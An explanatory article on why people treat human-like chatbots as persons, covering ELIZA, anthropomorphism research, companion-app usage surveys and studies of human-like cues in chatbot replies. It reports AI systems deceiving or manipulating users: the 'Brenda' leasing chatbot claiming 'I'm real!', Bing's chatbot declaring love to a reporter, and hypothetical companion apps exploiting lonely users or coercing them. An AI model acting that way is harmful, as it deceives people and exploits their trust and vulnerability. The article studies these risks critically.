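# Human-like chatbots: why people treat them as persons, and the evidence on manipulation and lost human contact

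## What human-like chatbots are and why they worry people

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, by text or voice. People readily treat chatbots as persons, often while knowing that they are talking to software. They thank them, confide in them and sometimes fall in love with them, and a few conclude that the program is conscious. People have treated chatbots this way since the first ones were built, but it mattered little outside computer science until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and anyone could have a fluent conversation with a machine for free. Critics fear that companies will use this tendency to manipulate their customers, and that people will give machines the time and affection they used to give each other.

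### ELIZA and its users

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, the program that historians usually count as the first chatbot. Weizenbaum (1966) explained how it worked, with the stated aim of dispelling its magic. The user typed a sentence at a typewriter connected to a mainframe computer, and the computer typed a reply on the same typewriter. The replies came from a script, a list of keywords with rules attached to each. One rule splits the user's sentence into pieces around the keyword, and another combines some of the pieces with a stock phrase. For "It seems that you hate me", the splitting rule looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The combining rule keeps the third piece, "hate", and produces "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat any other verb the same way, because its rules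 don't use the verb's meaning.

Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* paper also describes a few devices that make the program's replies seem less mechanical. The program ranks keywords, so in "I know everybody laughed at me" it can skip "I", respond to "everybody" and ask who in particular the user is thinking of. When it reuses a rule, it gives a different stock phrase each time until the list runs out. When a sentence contains no keyword, it prints filler such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier. The largest keyword list Weizenbaum had tried held about fifty words.

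In the conversation Weizenbaum published, a woman types that her boyfriend made her come here, and the program returns her sentence with the pronouns changed. She adds that he says she is depressed much of the time, and the program prints that it is sorry to hear she is depressed. Towards the end she types the single word "Bullies", and the program asks whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. That reply looks insightful, although the program has only retrieved a stored sentence. The published conversation also makes the program look better than it was. Earlier versions of the dialogue survive in the MIT archives, and Eliza Archaeology's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), a post from a research project on the program's history, concludes from them that somebody tidied the dialogue before publication and that Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations.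 In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe getting the original code running again on an emulated computer of the period, so anyone can now have an unedited conversation with the program.

The script, named DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to keep talking by repeating their own words back to them. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist may appear to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. With DOCTOR, the user supplied that purpose. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, reports that the instructions helped by telling newcomers to imagine a problem and pretend they were really talking to a psychiatrist, and that the replies got worse very quickly once a user stopped playing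 the part.

Even so, some users proved "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. In the best-known story, Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was only a program, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as evidence of how strong the illusion was, and by 1976 he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The anecdote is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a person typing about private matters may want her employer out of the room even if she knows she is typing to a machine. Weizenbaum published no count of how many users reacted this way, or how strongly.

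In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, and cites an outline of experiments, signed by Weizenbaum, that was found in the MIT archives. The experiments never took place. Shrager also, in effect, disputes calling ELIZA's users "delusional". He argues that people constantly assign meaning to what they hear, that they could not hold a conversation otherwise, and that ELIZA's users did the same with a program. Later writers gave the name "Eliza effect" to the tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than is there.

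### Anthropomorphism, cues and kinds of product

The wider term is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities, such as feelings, intentions or consciousness, to something that is not human. Shevlin points out in *All too human?* that the word usually implies a mistake, and that this implication depends on a science of consciousness in which very little is agreed. Shevlin thinks it highly unlikely that present systems are conscious, but calls the foundation for such claims fragile. It is safer to use the word only to describe what the user does, without implying anything about the nature of the system.

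Shevlin also distinguishes playful from sincere attribution of mental states. A reader can call a character in a novel jealous without believing that the character exists, and some people talk about their chatbot the same way, while others mean what they say. The difference affects the risks, because someone convinced that a chatbot returns their love has more reason to put it ahead of their friends than someone who regards it as an interactive video game. Many users are probably somewhere between the two.

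A human-like cue is a feature of a system's wording, voice, timing or appearance that invites anthropomorphism. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a 2023 report by the American consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, lists many of them, including the pronoun "I", a chat window like the ones people use to write to friends, an "um" or a pause before a word, a realistic voice, a face, emojis, opinions, and anecdotes about a life the software has not had. Designers add some of these cues on purpose, but *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that others result from training. Developers train language models (the systems behind current chatbots) to predict the next word in text written mostly by people, who constantly write about their own states and experiences. A developer who wants a less human-like chatbot therefore has to remove cues as well as avoid adding them.

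Emotional emulation is when a system produces words or speech that resemble expressions of feeling, whether or not the system has feelings. ELIZA's "I am sorry" was a small early example. In a famous case in February 2023, an early version of the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine generated declarations of love for the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose and claims that he was unhappy in his marriage.

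Two kinds of product produce such text. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots sold for friendship, romance or emotional support. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, serve many tasks, from writing code to planning meals, and people may also use them for company. The distinction is based on what the seller offers, and users can ignore it. This matters for regulation because, Shevlin warns, rules aimed at companion products may miss tutors, coaches and assistants that people have come to rely on for the same purposes.

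### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Complaints about chatbots often conflate persuasion, manipulation and coercion, which deserve different responses. Suppose a user's subscription to a companion app is about to run out. If the app only shows what the paid version adds and what it costs, it is attempting persuasion, because it offers reasons the user can check and reject. Manipulation works by concealment or by exploiting an emotion or weakness. The app would be manipulating a lonely user if its character sent a message about how unbearable the separation would be. Coercion works by threat and leaves the person no acceptable way to refuse. The company would be coercing the user if it threatened, through the same character, to publish the user's secrets unless they paid.

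Those examples are invented, but there is a documented case of manipulation by concealment. Public Citizen describes "Brenda", a chatbot that handled enquiries for thousands of properties across the United States. When customers asked whether they were talking to a machine, it answered "I'm real!", and the human staff who supervised it had orders never to reveal that it was a chatbot. A label would have prevented that deceit, but it would do less to prevent manipulation through feeling, which can work even when users know they are talking to a machine.

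It is hard to say when warmth is manipulative. A friendly tone gives a customer no reason to buy anything, yet few people call friendly shop assistants manipulative. The difference seems to be whether the seller uses warmth to target a customer's weakness, which is hard to judge from a single message. Akbulut and colleagues name both manipulation and coercion as dangers for users who have come to trust a system and grown attached to it.

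### What might happen to human contact

There are three competing hypotheses about how chatbots affect the way people deal with each other. Under the displacement hypothesis, chatbots replace some of the time, effort or closeness that people would otherwise share with each other. Time is limited, and human company may seem like hard work compared with a chatbot that is always available and never gets annoyed. Under the compensation hypothesis, chatbots provide company that people lack, so lonely people benefit most. Under the enhancement hypothesis, people who already have good relationships benefit most. For example, rehearsing a difficult apology with a chatbot is more useful to someone who has a friend to apologise to.

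The hypotheses are hard to tell apart. If a survey finds that heavy users are lonelier than other people, either displacement (the use made them lonely) or compensation (the loneliness made them use it) could explain the result. To tell which, researchers need to know how lonely people were before they started and how their time with others changed afterward. To test enhancement, they also need to compare how much people with many friends benefit with how much people with few do. All three hypotheses may be true of different people, or of the same person in different years.

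Americans were spending less time with their friends before ChatGPT existed. Public Citizen cites the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness, which reports that this time fell by 20 hours a month between 2003 and 2020. Supporters of human-like chatbots can use the figure to show a need that chatbots might meet, but critics can use it too, since the advisory lists technology that displaces in-person contact among the harms.

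### How many people use chatbots for company

Social use of chatbots is already common. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults, whose demographics matched the census, before enrolling them in a month-long trial. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants were the most common choice, at 68%, compared with 5% for products designed for companionship. Younger people were more likely to have used AI in this way. The odds fell by about 2% for each year of age, so a fifty-year-old's odds were a little over half of a twenty-year-old's. Heavy users of AI in general were eleven times as likely as others to have done so. Participants had agreed to a trial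 in which they might talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month, so they may have been keener on AI than most people, which would push the figures up.

In the United States, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users made significant emotional or social use of AI. YouGov conducted the survey in May 2026, interviewing 4,000 adults and then a representative 1,000 who used AI regularly, according to 김 (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, an article on a South Korean news site. The rate hardly varied with race, sex or education. The British and American questions are worded too differently for the gap between 33% and 27% to show a national difference or a trend.

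The same article cites a recruitment service's survey of 1,110 young Korean job-seekers, 70% of whom had confided a worry to a generative AI system. Asked where they turn first with a problem, 31% said a friend, 26% AI, 18% family and 13% a romantic partner. Young people looking for work online don't represent Koreans in general, but the ranking is striking even for them. The number of people who might confide in a chatbot is also growing. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports Pew Research Center figures showing that 49% of American adults now use chatbots for some purpose, up from 33% two years earlier.

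### The warning and the reply to it

Public Citizen warned about human-like chatbots when far fewer people used them. Its argument starts from the Eliza effect, people's tendency to infer a mind from fluent talk even when a label says "AI". A company can strengthen or weaken this effect through the chatbot's design. Market research, most of it older than ChatGPT, links human-like design with liking, trust, continued use and willingness to buy or comply. So a company that sells advertising or goods has a motive to make its chatbot as human-like as it can, and to collect what trusting users disclose. The report calls abuse of the tendency to infer a mind "dishonest anthropomorphism", a term from the philosopher Evan Selinger and the lawyer Brenda Leong.

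The second half of the warning is about isolation. Chatbots may take over roles that friends, partners and therapists used to fill, and Public Citizen expects children, older people and people with mental illness to be most at risk. It quotes a user of My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging service Snapchat, who turned to it because they were lonely and didn't want to "bother real people". It also cites press reports of more serious cases, including the suicide of a Belgian man after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. Single cases like these show that such things can happen, but not how often they do or how much the chatbot contributed. Public Citizen objects to human-like cues that add little usefulness and create a strong false impression, rather than to all human-like design. A satellite navigator that reads directions aloud, for example, is harmless because the voice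 makes the device more useful and doesn't mislead anyone about what it can do.

Investors and some users say the same products do people good. Connie Chan, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that chatbots do not gossip, disappear or undermine people, so they offer "judgment-free friendship" in which users can be honest. Her firm led a $150 million investment in Character.AI, which gives her a financial interest in this view, but others without one make a similar case. Shevlin lists relief from loneliness and help in working through past traumas among the significant benefits, if developers and regulators act responsibly. Kirk and colleagues point to accounts of better mood, less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts. People with nobody to call late at night may otherwise have no conversation at all.

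Half of the Americans in the Elon survey who use AI in this way said it makes them feel better when they are stressed or upset. But among Americans overall, more think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help, according to a Pew report (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*), though views differ by age and race. The two results need not conflict, since a chatbot could improve someone's mood one evening and still leave them worse off after a year of use.

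## Why people see a mind in a chatbot

People see a mind in only some machines, and some people see one in a chatbot far more readily than others do. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed three factors to explain such differences. The first is how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit the thing in question. The other two are motives, namely the desire to understand and predict the things around us and the desire for company. The theory is older than today's chatbots, and many of its early tests involved pets, gadgets and gods, but it is easy to apply to conversations with them.

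### Three factors in one conversation

Suppose a man who has just moved to a new city tells a chatbot that his landlord has kept his deposit. The chatbot replies that this sounds really stressful, asks about the terms of his contract, and advises him to wait a week before complaining.

People make sense of unfamiliar things by reasoning from what they know best, which is themselves and other people. The more a thing resembles a human, the more of that knowledge it brings to mind. Eyes or a voice can be enough, according to *Are you looking at me*, a Chicago Booth article about Epley's research. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) adds gestures and the sense that a robot belongs to one's own group. The chatbot in the example has only words, but everyone who had previously told the man that something sounded stressful was a person with some idea of what stress is.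 The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting impression "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

Other knowledge can correct this first guess. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) points out that young children attribute human qualities to animals very freely, and do so less as they learn what animals are like. The man may know that he is typing to software, but unless he also knows something about how a language model produces sentences, he has nothing to put in place of the human explanation.

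The next evening he asks again, and this time the chatbot advises him to send a formal demand at once. He has to decide which advice to follow, and thinking that the chatbot was being cautious the day before explains the change and helps him choose. A software engineer might instead put the change down to the randomness with which the model picks its words. According to Waytz and colleagues, the wish to predict something leads people to anthropomorphize it only if it can call a human to mind, and someone who has a better-fitting idea may use that instead.

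The third factor is that he knows nobody in the city. Sympathy is company only if it comes from somebody, so he has a reason to see a person behind the words. A man typing the same complaint with his wife beside him doesn't have that reason.

### Unpredictable machines

The wish to predict is the least obvious of the three factors, and as of 2010 researchers had tested it the least. Waytz and colleagues began by asking students how often their computers went wrong. In a group of 49, students whose computers went wrong more often were more likely to feel that the machine had a mind of its own. The correlation was 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In another group of 63, who answered a question about the computer's beliefs and desires, the correlation was 0.34. Students who understand computers poorly might both have more trouble with them and describe them more fancifully,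 so the researchers followed up with an experiment.

Researchers asked 32 people to rate 30 robotic gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that Clocky would do one or the other and that the owner could not choose which. Participants attributed more mind, will and emotion to gadgets described as unpredictable, even though they had been told to take the questions literally. The effect was reliable but small, with averages of 2.02 and 1.69 on a scale from 1 to 7, and most people still thought the gadgets had hardly any mind. When 23 other volunteers judged similar gadgets in a brain scanner, their brain activity resembled that of people thinking about other people's minds, which suggests that the answers were more than a figure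 of speech. In a last experiment, treating something as human-like made it seem easier to predict.

If these results apply to chatbots, an erratic chatbot could seem more human than a reliable one. This is a guess, because the participants only read about the gadgets.

### Loneliness and the wish for company

The first evidence for the third factor came from lonely people. Waytz and colleagues summarise studies in which chronically lonely people attributed more human qualities to pets, gadgets and celestial bodies. When experimenters made people feel lonely, those people believed more strongly in God and described their pets as more human-like. If people respond to chatbots in the same way, those with the least human company should be the most inclined to see one as a person.

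Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested that prediction, and it failed. They randomly assigned people either to exchange texts with the companion app Replika or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Before learning their task, participants filled in a standard 20-item loneliness questionnaire and rated their desire to connect, that is, how much they wanted company, support and someone to talk to "right now". Later they rated how far the chatbot had feelings, intentions and consciousness, and how humanlike it was. Among the 78 people who completed the study with Replika, these ratings were practically unrelated to loneliness at the start (a correlation of 0.03) but were related to the desire to connect (0.40). Some participants also attributed mental states to the word games, perhaps seeing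 them as an opponent, but this was almost unrelated to the desire to connect (0.07).

With only 78 people, the study could have missed a modest link with loneliness, of up to about 0.25. Guingrich and Graziano also didn't randomly assign the desire to connect, so the cause may be something else that goes along with it. They used two statistical methods to compare it with 28 other characteristics measured on the first day. Apart from attitudes to AI, such as whether the person already believed that AI systems can have agency, the desire to connect was the only predictor that both methods retained. To some extent, then, people who saw a mind in Replika already had the idea when they started using it.

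Attachment anxiety, the fear of being rejected by people one is close to, also seems to matter more than loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano cite a 2016 study by Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci that found it the stronger predictor. These findings may be consistent with the older ones because people react to loneliness differently. Some people who have been lonely for years come to distrust others and stop looking for contact, and they may want company less than a sociable person does. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo named the desire for contact as their third factor, so the newer results fit their theory quite well, but they are evidence against using loneliness as a measure of that desire.

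### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves went further, claiming that people follow social rules with computers regardless of what they believe about the machines. This claim became known as "computers are social actors". On this view the response is mindless, which *Talking body*, a study of artificial agents' bodies and voices, defines as instinctive or lacking in deliberation. Nass and Reeves reasoned that human brains evolved when only living creatures behaved socially, so people still react socially to anything that gives a social signal. They believed this was true of everyone, including experienced computer users, and distinguished it from anthropomorphism, which they considered a conscious belief.

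Nass and his colleagues tested indirectly whether people are polite to computers, because asking them wouldn't be conclusive. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, people who think it wrong to insult a computer can't give a good reason. If politeness is just a habit, for instance, it is odd that they don't thank a rock for being strong. People tend to judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks for their opinion, so the researchers checked whether people also judge a computer's work more kindly when that computer asks.

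A computer presented Stanford students with 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. It then tested them, showed every student the same score, eight out of twelve, and praised its own teaching. It had no voice or face and never used the word "I". Afterwards the students answered questions about its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. On an index of how favourable the answers were, those who used the same computer averaged 5.6 and those who moved averaged 4.5. Each group had ten students.

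Other experiments had similar results. People preferred computers that flattered them, viewed a computer more favourably when it was labelled a teammate, and applied gender stereotypes to machines. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of research on animated helpers, reports that people also preferred computers that praised other computers over those that praised themselves.

Nearly thirty years after the politeness experiment, Heyselaar repeated it with the original scripts and 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands (*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, 2023). Both groups averaged 5.7, which didn't support the politeness prediction. Leichtmann and Nitsch had tested the same idea with a robot in 2020, modelling their test on *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), and their data didn't support the prediction either.

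Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s, a computer that taught and gave marks was unfamiliar to most people, even to students who typed on one every day, and it no longer is. This would explain why later researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016. It fits less well with a text chatbot in 2003, which produced no such response although few people can have been used to chatbots then. Heyselaar also mentions the possibility that today's students assume all computers share data and were being polite on both computers. Their scores give this slight support, since both groups were as favourable as the polite group in the original study, but Dutch students in 2022 and American students thirty years earlier may use rating scales differently.

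The claim that all people respond socially to all computers looks wrong, then, but a modern chatbot gives far more social signals than a desktop tutor that avoided the word "I". *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the theory should still hold for chatbots because they give these signals and because they are new. The evidence is mixed. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated an earlier marketing study and again found that a conversational style gave customers more of a sense that someone was there, which improved their view of the brand. But most effects were smaller than in the original, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm the chatbot seemed. *One size fits all?* (2026) reports that people were less considerate towards robots than towards other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit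 a robot.

According to a revised version of the theory, described in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026), people who talk to machines often enough learn habits for it that are separate from those they use with people. For example, someone might say "please" to a chatbot and still close the window in the middle of its answer, though they wouldn't walk away from a shop assistant who was still speaking.

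### Agency and experience

People who see a mind in a chatbot may be attributing different things to it. Psychologists usually divide the perception of minds into two dimensions, agency and experience, following a 2007 study by Gray, Gray and Wegner. Agency is the capacity to plan, communicate, exercise self-control and act morally. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain, pleasure or hunger. Some researchers count consciousness as part of experience, while others, as Guingrich and Graziano note, measure it as a third dimension.

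People can attribute agency and experience separately. They may think a chess program plans brilliantly but feels nothing, or that a newborn baby feels a great deal but plans nothing. Someone who credits a chatbot with agency may rely too heavily on its advice, while someone who credits it with experience may worry about hurting it or believe that it loves them. Freire and colleagues warn that believing a chatbot has agency gives no grounds for believing it has experience, since a system can be competent without having any welfare to protect.

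The motives in the three-factor theory may also bear on this division. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) starts from the premise that people think about what is going on in someone else's mind because they want to be close to their friends and to anticipate their enemies. The man with the landlord has both motives at once, since he wants the chatbot's sympathy and needs to know whether its advice is any good.

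### A four-minute chat in ten countries

Most of this research predates chatbots that can talk fluently about anything, and much of it used students in rich countries. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tried to address both problems. For their first study, they recruited 1,100 people through a survey company, 200 in the United States and 100 in each of nine other countries, with samples meant to match each country's population. All but one of the authors worked at Google Research, and the other did the work there. Google has an interest in human-like chatbots.

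Between August and October 2024, each participant chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, in their own language, about everyday subjects such as food. Participants knew they were talking to an AI system, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot never to claim a body, emotions or any other human quality. Participants then rated the chatbot on ten five-point scales and explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not. The researchers excluded another 481 people, most for failing an attention check.

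Even with these precautions, 68% rated the chatbot somewhat or completely human-like, and 25% rated it machine-like. For intelligence, 90% chose one of the two highest points on the scale, as did 78% for empathy and 75% for consciousness. In addition, 76% said they would prefer a more human-like chatbot than the one they had just used.

Their written answers look very different. Three researchers read a sample, listed the things people mentioned, and added ideas from earlier theories. They then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model sort all 1,100 responses.

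| What participants mentioned | Share |
|---|---|
| Flow of the conversation | 32.1% |
| Understanding the user's perspective | 24.4% |
| Speed of response | 22.5% |
| Authenticity | 18.4% |
| Intelligence | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 5.5% |
| Consciousness, morality, soul or warmth | under 0.5% each |

Three-quarters of the participants called the chatbot conscious when asked to rate it on a scale, but at most five people mentioned consciousness unprompted. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people find chatbots human-like because of how they write and respond, rather than because they imagine a sentient being. The researchers suspect that the scales gave people the idea of consciousness.

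That may be right, but the written answers can't prove it. Participants were asked what had made them feel that they were, or weren't, talking to a human, which encourages them to name something they noticed. Someone asked why a voice on the telephone sounded human would probably mention its pauses and intonation, and hardly ever consciousness, even if they had no doubt that the caller was conscious. The percentages also combine praise and complaint, so "speed of response" includes both people who thought the chatbot replied too fast for a human and people who thought its speed was natural. The table shows which features people attend to, but not much about what they think lies behind those features. In a second experiment, making the chatbot more human-like raised several ratings but left those for consciousness about the same, which suggests that seeming human and seeming conscious are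 at least partly separate.

### Countries and ages

The ten countries fell into two groups. The average rating for human-likeness was 3.98 out of 5 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Ratings tended to be higher in countries that are culturally more distant from the United States, with a correlation of 0.52, but ten countries are too few to rule out chance. The four countries with the lower ratings are also the richest of the ten, so money, schooling or long exposure to technology may explain the difference better than culture does.

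Japan's place among the sceptics is surprising because writers often expect Japanese people to see minds in machines more readily, given that some of the country's religious traditions attribute spirit to objects. Research by Spatola and colleagues, which Freire and colleagues review, suggests that this expectation is too simple. The researchers showed people interactions between humans and robots and asked how plausible various interpretations were. East Asian participants who believed more strongly in spirits in nature were more likely to credit the robots with thought, but no more likely to credit them with emotion. Western participants with stronger beliefs of this kind were more likely to credit the robots with emotion, but no more likely to credit them with thought. The same kind of belief may therefore lead people in different places to attribute different mental abilities to robots.

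Ratings of human-likeness also varied with age, rising from youth to middle age and then falling. The coefficients that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report put the peak at about 48, with twenty-year-olds and people in their mid-seventies both giving ratings a little under half a point lower. In the British survey by Kirk and colleagues, the young were the most likely to use AI for company, even though they were not the age group that found chatbots most human-like in the first study, where the ratings followed a chat about food.

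Men and women gave similar ratings, as did heavy and light users of AI. The second result is some evidence against the idea that social responses wear off with familiarity, since heavy users should then have found the chatbot less human-like. Perhaps heavy users had stopped noticing how strange the chatbot was. Or familiarity may weaken the response, but people who find chatbots human-like may also be the ones who keep using them, so the two effects cancel out.

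### Do people believe that chatbots are conscious?

Survey results vary widely with the question asked. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), an overview of the scientific debate, cites a 2023 study in which most participants attributed at least some degree of consciousness to the language model GPT-3, to a voice chatbot and to a robot vacuum cleaner. Clara Colombatto, a University of Waterloo psychologist who ran a survey about ChatGPT, explained the impression by pointing to language. TrendWatching quoted her as saying that "a conversation alone" can make people think an agent has a mind. The result for the vacuum cleaner suggests that language can't be the only reason, and that "some degree" is a very easy standard to meet. People still rate the sentience of AI systems well below that of living things.

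The figure is much lower when people are asked a stricter question. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) found, in nationally representative surveys, that about 17% of Americans think some current AI systems are sentient, compared with 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT. The share who thought AI had emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023, when most people first encountered fluent chatbots, but by 2026 it had fallen back to its 2021 level. Americans also felt less socially connected to AI than before.

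*AI and Consciousness* describes a growing public readiness to see current technology as conscious, but these figures don't support that for the United States. Chatbots became far more capable over those five years and far more people used them, so the belief should have spread if fluent conversation were enough to produce it. The rise and fall of attributed feelings looks more like Heyselaar's novelty effect. It would also fit the three-factor theory, if people have gradually learned enough about chatbots to have something other than a human to compare them with.

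The gap between 17% and the 75% in the ten-country study is partly because most of that study's sample lived outside the United States. It also depends on what people mean by their answers, so Shevlin's distinction between playful and sincere attribution applies here too. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) adds a distinction between direct attributions, such as "ChatGPT is conscious", and indirect ones, such as "it cares", which imply consciousness without mentioning it. A woman might tell a friend that her chatbot cares about her, rate it four out of five for consciousness after a pleasant chat, and tell a pollster that no AI is sentient. Only her answer to the pollster commits her to a view about AI in general, and she may never have thought about the question before.

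## Which features make a chatbot seem human

The three-factor theory mostly explains what users bring to a conversation. How human a chatbot seems also depends on the chatbot, above all on two groups of human-like cues in its text. Self-referential cues, such as the word "I" and claims to have a childhood, a body, wishes or moods, describe the chatbot in human terms. Relational cues concern the user and include sympathy, assurances that the user's feelings make sense, and talk of friendship. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues give examples of both, from the mild "I really don't like pop music" to "I feel lonely when you're not around".

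The two groups of features raise different objections. If a chatbot says "I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger", anyone who knows what a chatbot is can see that this is false. "That sounds stressful" may well be true, and a user has little reason to object to it. Self-disclosure belongs to both groups. A chatbot that claims to get nervous before meetings, just like the user, describes an inner state and also builds some closeness.

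*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) divides the cues differently, sorting 17 behaviours into five categories, including separate ones for autonomy and identity. Its examples of self-referential language include replies that begin "As an AI language model, I", so a chatbot can give a humanlike cue even while saying it is an AI.

### One reply, cue by cue

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnthroBench, a test for 14 human-like behaviours in a chatbot's replies. In the paper's example, a user who feels anxious at parties asks how the chatbot deals with uncomfortable situations, and the reply contains cues of nearly every kind.

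| Words in the reply | Cue | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how you feel" | Empathy | Relational |
| "Social anxiety can be really challenging" | Validation | Relational |
| "For me, I've found it helpful" | First-person pronouns, personal history | Self-referential |
| "take some deep breaths" | A body | Self-referential |
| "remind myself that most people are focused on themselves" | Inner states | Self-referential |
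| "I'll step outside for a few minutes" | Physical movement | Self-referential |

Together, the self-referential phrases are also a relational cue, relatability, because they suggest that the chatbot has the same problem as the user. The reply ends with a question about what has worked for the user so far, which keeps the conversation going.

Some of the human-like cues in a conversation are there because the user asked for them. In this example, the user had asked the chatbot about itself, and an honest answer would have had to begin by explaining that it doesn't go to parties. The advice itself didn't need the cues, since "Breathe slowly, arrive before the crowd, and go outside if it gets too much" would help just as well.

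### Voice, names, timing and memory

Other cues lie outside the content of the text. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) lists signs of identity, such as a face or an apparent gender, and signs in behaviour, such as emoticons and timing. It also distinguishes the design from the user's response to it. People see sad or happy faces in car headlights that nobody designed to look like faces, and a design full of human-like cues may not make anyone see a person.

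The evidence on voice comes largely from assistants such as Siri and Alexa. In research that Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues review, people had more emotional trust in an assistant, and a stronger sense that someone was there, when its voice was realistic rather than synthetic. People also applied gender stereotypes to assistants with female-sounding voices. Developers can also use timing, a subtler cue, by making a chatbot show a "typing" icon or pause before it answers. The pause makes the chatbot slightly less useful, so its main purpose is presumably to make the chatbot seem human.

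Memory is harder to classify because it is both useful and human-like. A chatbot that remembers a user's allergy gives better recipes, and it also behaves like someone who has been paying attention. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days. Some used a model that drew on their earlier conversations, some used one that drew on a survey they had filled in, and the rest used one that had no information about them. Both personalised groups sought advice and shared information differently from the third group.

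In their month-long British trial, Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the model had a memory and how relationship-seeking it was. More relationship-seeking versions expressed more personality and feeling, disclosed more about themselves and signalled more investment in the user. On a 100-point scale from "tool" to "friend", memory moved people's ratings 3 points towards "friend", while a relationship-seeking style moved them 14. Participants could usually tell whether the model had a memory. But among those whose model had none, people using relationship-seeking versions gave ratings 13 points higher for whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations. This may be because people expect someone warm to remember them.

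A chatbot can also return to something the user said earlier in a conversation. In *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then switched to practical questions about a school project. Several messages later, when the user only needed to find the marking criteria, the model included advice on what to do if the search set off another attack. Kwok and colleagues don't know whether users would find this attentive or unnecessary.

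### Four chatbots of 2024

AnthroBench gives the most detailed picture of how often chatbots produce these cues, though the models in the original study are now old. Ibrahim and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. They looked for four kinds of behaviour:

- claims of personhood (sentience, a personal history, personal relationships and first-person pronouns)
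- inner states (desires, emotions and agency)
- a body (physical form, movement and the senses)
- relationship-building (empathy, validation, relatability and explicit references to a friendship or romance with the user).

The researchers wrote 120 opening questions to draw out such behaviour, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight situations, including planning a trip, looking for a new career, coping with burnout and trying to make friends with the chatbot. Each of the 960 conversations had five turns, each consisting of one user message and one reply. Another language model wrote the user's messages, and three more judged whether each reply contained a given behaviour. Human raters checked a sample. For first-person pronouns, the researchers counted words.

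The four models showed similar patterns of behaviour. Relationship-building was the most frequent kind, followed by the use of first-person pronouns. Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of the messages from every model. Conversations about friendship and life coaching contained the most human-like behaviour. The opening questions invited such behaviour, for example by asking about the chatbot's childhood. Most people never ask this in ordinary use, so the frequencies don't apply there. The frequencies could also be higher with users who push the models, which the simulated users didn't do.

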